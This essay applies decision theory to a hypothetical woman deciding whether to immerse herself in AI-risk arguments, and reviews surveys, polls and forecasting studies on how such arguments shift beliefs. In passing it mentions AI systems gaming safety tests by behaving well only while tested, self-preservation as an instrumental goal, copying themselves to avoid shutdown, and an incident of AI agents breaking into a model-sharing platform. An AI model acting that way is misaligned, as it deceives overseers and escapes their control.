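In all these cases, Ana could list what she might learn. But new arguments sometimes introduce ideas that nobody had listed, and she can't assign a credence to a possibility she hasn't thought of. Bykvist points out that ordinary decision theory allows uncertainty about which state of the world is actual but not about which states are possible. Economists use the term "awareness of unawareness" for the position of someone who knows she has blind spots. The blind spot might be how a life would feel, as in Paul's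 cases, or scientific discoveries that a planner expects but can't yet describe.

Growing awareness can change a person's mind without giving her any new facts. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a conservative rule: when a person becomes aware of a new possibility, she should assign it some probability but keep the relative probabilities of the old ones the same. If she thought rain twice as likely as snow, she should still think so after hearing of sleet.

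Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires this. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she will be working late, but that evening he sees her enter his best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning his surprise birthday party, a possibility he had never considered. He should now think an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, because friends planning a party would also explain what he saw.

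AI risk arguments can work the same way. Suppose Ana once thought high and low risk equally likely, and then heard that AI systems had done well in safety tests. She assumed that they would do this well with probability 0.2 if the risk was high and 0.8 if it was low, which gave her a credence of 0.2 in high risk. Then she reads that a dangerous system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, which had never occurred to her. If she now thinks that systems would do this well with probability 0.6 even if the risk was high, her credence should be 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43. That is enough for her to change career, though she has learned nothing new about any actual system.

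Ana can't use Good's theorem to show in advance that such a change will be for the better. The proof adds up the value of choosing well after each possible result, and she can't include a result she can't describe.

Jennifer Carr's *Epistemic Expansions* approaches the problem through the value of concepts. Philosophers use "epistemic utility" for how good a set of credences is as a picture of the world, whatever its practical use. They normally compare only sets of credences about the same claims, but Carr wants to compare people with different conceptual resources, meaning different abilities to distinguish possibilities. Before Ana has the idea of a system that recognises tests, she has no credence about it, high or low. Carr's approach could explain why gaining the idea might improve her beliefs even if she remained unsure whether any such system existed.

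It is hard to say how much a new concept is worth. The obvious method is to add up the value of each of a person's credences, but Carr points out that this leads to something like the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, where a vast number of lives barely worth living outweighs a smaller number of excellent ones. In the same way, a huge number of barely valuable credences could outweigh a few excellent ones, so someone who mastered the vocabulary of astrology might score higher than a good physicist who had never heard of it. Taking the average avoids this, but it can lower a person's score when she acquires an important idea that she is still unsure about.

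Carr's approach also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same, so it addresses only half of a transformative choice. Even with a good measure of epistemic value, Ana wouldn't know how much of her career to risk for better concepts. A sect could also give her many new concepts, but they would improve her understanding only if they picked out something real.

Still, much planning is possible. Steele and Stefánsson note that people can learn which situations tend to raise possibilities they hadn't considered. Ana can predict that six months in an unfamiliar field will bring her more new ideas than another six months in her job, even though she can't predict what those ideas will be. She can also add a row to her list for "something I haven't thought of" and ask how much it would have to matter to change her decision.

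Suppose she gives that row a credence of 0.1 and shrinks her other credences in proportion. On the possibilities she can describe, keeping her career is now ahead by 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08. To reverse this, changing career would have to be better by more than 10.8 if the unforeseen possibility came true. The largest difference in her table is 10, so she can keep her career for now without worrying much about what she may have missed. If she gives the unforeseen possibility a credence of 0.2, any difference above 4.8 would reverse the result, so her decision is much less secure.

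Ana can't calculate what to do about an idea she doesn't have, but she can avoid choices that would leave her unable to respond to it. If she takes leave instead of resigning, she can go back if a new idea counts against the career change, or resign if one counts in favour of it. She can also find some of the missing ideas with little effort. For example, she can learn from a one-page summary how a dangerous system might pass a safety test, and then give that possibility a credence like any other.

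## Evidence on where readers of AI risk arguments end up

Ana's credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 don't come from a study, and a real person in her position would want to base hers on what has happened to others. Ideally, researchers would recruit people who had volunteered for six months of immersion and randomly assign half to start at once and half to wait. They would ask everyone about their beliefs, their work and what they cared about at the start, at the end and some years later. The group that waited would show how many people would have changed careers without the immersion.

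The study would have to be large. Ana's decision depends on whether her chance of ending convinced is below about 0.156, so she needs to tell 0.15 from 0.2. Researchers would have to follow almost 900 people through the immersion to estimate a proportion of that size to within 2.5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Ana would still face the reference-class problem, because those people might not be much like her.

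Existing studies fall well short of this, but several of them bear on part of the question.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

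Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience the same questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop the technology largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them.

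The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change. Both figures are midpoints of ranges, so the median rises by 20 points when the middle answer moves up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers to the subject moved most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change in points |
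|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

How much people had heard before was not significantly correlated with their first estimates, so the newcomers' estimates didn't rise more just because they started lower. Perhaps people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account. But the top row contains only 15 people, and the fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known before.

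The Harvard audience attended voluntarily and was already worried when it arrived, so it is a poor guide to the public. It may be a better guide to Ana, who would also be choosing to go. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a similar question that did not assume companies proceed unimpeded, and their median answer was 5 per cent.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. Some people would probably have changed their answers after an hour spent on something unrelated, and others may have felt they should appear persuaded, although the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but a researcher with no stake in the result might have included a control talk.

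Kestin and Soares report no later follow-up, so the higher estimates may have lasted for years or only days. They also didn't ask whether anyone meant to change jobs. A person could put the risk at 70 per cent and still keep the same job, which would place them in Ana's "concerned" row rather than the "convinced" row.

People's average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little before. Those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that they were genuinely updating their beliefs. This is weak evidence, because an argument that persuades people whether or not it is true would also make them more confident.

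### Familiarity and concern among experts

If AI risk arguments worry newcomers, the people who know the arguments best might be the most worried. Field (2025) looked for this pattern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Field asked them how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research and whether they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

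Many of the experts didn't know the AI safety terms. For example, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Scalable oversight means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew that term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

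The correlations give little support to Field's suggestion that scepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Whether experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about such risks was almost unrelated to their familiarity with any of the terms.

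Even a strong correlation between familiarity and concern wouldn't show what caused it. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. A job in AI safety could also lead people both to learn the terms and to worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, and they presumably applied because they already cared about the subject. Someone who met the arguments years ago and thought them silly would have had little reason to learn the terms. Field measured familiarity and concern in the same survey, so the results fit all of these explanations.

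Field also ran a small experiment within the survey. Each expert read a passage chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Agreement with the statements shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read.

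### Larger experiments, smaller doses

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three much larger randomised experiments, with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines didn't draw attention away from present harms, which worried people much more than catastrophe did. This is useful evidence about the effects of news coverage, but reading headlines is very different from half a year of study.

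*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four informal polls of about 570 members of the American public. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one whole argument for the danger, and then estimated the chance again. In the main poll, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

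One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling argument that AI is a threat to humanity. Respondents who entered their estimates with a slider changed them much more often than those who didn't, in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. Some of the apparent persuasion in surveys like this is therefore noise, which is another reason to want a control group at Harvard.

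In the first poll, each argument had counterarguments listed beneath it. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. These are small numbers from a casual poll, but they suggest Ana's conclusion could depend heavily on who chooses what she reads alongside the case for concern.

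### Eight weeks of disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the exposure most like Ana's. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, meaning people with outstanding records of predicting events. The sceptics first read material on the risk. The two groups then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

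The sceptics' estimates barely changed. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Five of them raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, but three of the six gave the political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

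When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers largely matched those the other side had given, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the two sides still disagreed. A person can therefore spend 80 hours on these arguments, learn to state them well and remain about as unconvinced as she was at the start.

The sceptics, however, were unusual because the institute had picked them for giving extinction from AI a chance below 1 per cent in an earlier tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in that tournament discussed such risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. So by 2023 the sceptics had heard much of the case and remained unpersuaded. The Harvard newcomers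 had heard little of it and had come to a talk with an alarming title. Ana's knowledge is similar to the newcomers', but her temperament could be like either group's.

The sceptics met the worried side as opponents, and other sceptics were reading the same forum, whereas Ana's only peers during her immersion would be people who already accept the arguments. For both the sceptics and the worried group, one of the most informative signs of whether they would change their minds was whether their peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people treat a trusted peer's change of mind as evidence, though it might also be conformity.

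*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so a reader cannot simply side with whichever group has predicted AI better. Both groups also expected at least one important advance too late. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

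The project is also three years old. At the time, the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but they expected to become more worried if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Someone reading the same arguments today can also consider what AI systems have done since.

### Months and years later

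There is a little evidence on whether the arguments have lasting effects. Field took the statements in the expert survey from Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers about the risks. When Gates asked the researchers again five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. None of those who did something new had said during the interview that they were interested in working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue human aims. What people say right after hearing the arguments may therefore be a poor guide to what they do later.

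Ana would be wrong to use that 15 per cent as her chance of ending convinced, even though it is close to her break-even point. Doing something new at work might mean only adding a paper to a reading list. The researchers also judged for themselves what had influenced them, and nobody compared them with researchers who had not had the interview.

Personal accounts show that readers respond to these arguments in different ways. A data scientist in Finland wrote in 2022 about years of trying to form an opinion. Reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the best-known books on AI risk, made her take the risk less seriously. She found Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* more credible, and then joined an online course on AI safety. There she tracked down three people who had worked in machine learning before they became concerned, and all three said that *Superintelligence* had deeply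 influenced them. She ended with no coherent view. She had noticed that in discussions she acted like someone AI safety enthusiasts would like, and that only this persona's opinions were changing.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) describes the opposite problem. In 2022 the writer found a bleak essay by Yudkowsky intellectually convincing, but it didn't feel real and led to little action. Further reading, and even a job at an organisation focused on AI safety, made the writer more moderate. The writer had known the arguments for four years when the risk began to feel real in 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

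People mostly write such essays when something has happened to them, so the essays aren't evidence of how common each result is. They do show a problem with Ana's table. The data scientist fits none of its three endings, and the other writer would have counted as "concerned" after six months and perhaps as "convinced" after four years. Even if Ana declines, an event like the one at Hugging Face could still change her outlook.

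In these studies, researchers asked people how likely a catastrophe is, how confident they are and which statements they accept, but not how they value their changed lives. The writer who came to feel the risk describes being scared, but also clearer and more confident that the work is worthwhile. Nobody could convert that description into a utility such as −10 or +8. To measure such utilities, researchers would have to ask people how they value various possible lives before the immersion and again afterwards, then find a way to put both sets of answers on one scale. For now, the evidence doesn't justify narrowing Ana's range of 0.05 to 0.3 for ending convinced, and it has no bearing on her utilities.

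### Immersion in stages

Ana can learn little about herself from other people's results, so she could collect some of her own. She could begin with a limited trial, say one month of evenings and weekends, instead of choosing between six months and nothing, and decide in advance when to stop.

Her chance of ending up convinced was 0.05 if her settled career is the better guide to how she would react, and 0.3 if her habit of becoming absorbed in causes is the better guide. Suppose a trial would identify the better guide 80 per cent of the time. During it, she might watch whether she keeps to her planned hours and still sees her other friends. She continues only if the trial points to her career.

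| | Career is the better guide | Habit is the better guide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Value of the full immersion | +1.7 | −2.3 | |
| Contribution if she goes straight in | +0.68 | −1.38 | −0.70 |
| Contribution if she goes on only after a reassuring trial | +0.54 | −0.28 | +0.27 |

If we subtract 0.2 for her time and effort, the trial is still worth about 0.07, slightly more than staying at home. The gain comes entirely from being able to stop. She gives up some of the benefit in the good case to avoid most of the loss in the bad one.

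During the trial, she should read critics alongside advocates. This alone may not give her a balanced view, because in the AI Impacts poll a list of objections lowered people's estimates even when they thought the argument was good. To guard against this, she can also read the advocates' replies to the objections and note her credence after each step to see what changed it. As a check on her understanding, based on the forecasting project, she could write out the sceptics' case at the end of each stage and ask a sceptic whether it is fair. If she can no longer state their case fairly, she has probably stopped weighing the two sides. Passing doesn't mean her answer is right, because both groups of forecasters could pass and they still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred.

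Fixing a stopping point beforehand protects her from deciding in the middle of an exciting conversation. It could be a date, such as the end of the month, or a condition, such as missing a deadline at work or starting to draft a resignation letter. She and a friend should both be able to recognise it. "When I have heard enough" won't do, because the people around her will influence when she feels that she has.

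But the trial is only worth doing if she stops when the result is against continuing. In the example, it is better than staying at home only if the chance that she will carry on anyway is below about 7 per cent. The people most likely to carry on are those who are easily absorbed, and they are the people the stopping point is meant to protect.

She might carry on without weakness of will. Suppose the value she gives the convinced life rises by 3 every month while she is immersed, instead of jumping from −10 to +8 at the end. If her credences stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, immersion is worth 1.3 plus a fifth of that value.

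| When she asks | Her value for the convinced life | Value of immersion |
|---|---|---|
| Before she starts | −10 | −0.7 |
| After one month | −7 | −0.1 |
| After two months | −4 | +0.5 |

If she plans to stop after two months, by then she will think stopping is a mistake. Her values will have changed enough, through small shifts, to reverse her decision, even though she will have learned nothing about AI or her own chance of conversion that justifies continuing. If she plans to stop after one month, she will still want to, but only barely. This is a good reason to keep the first stage short and to spend a few weeks away from the group before starting another.

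Ana could also give the decision to a friend, much as Parfit's young Russian made his wife promise not to let him go back on his gift. The friend should ask what Ana has found out that would have changed her mind on the day she started. If she can name something, such as evidence she hadn't known about, there is a case for another stage, because holding her to the old date would mean ignoring what she has learned. If she can only answer that she now sees what matters, the friend should hold her to the old date. Ana still has to go along with this, since the friend can't force her. She may reread the note she wrote at the start about what she cared about and why she meant to stop, and feel a little sorry for her earlier self.
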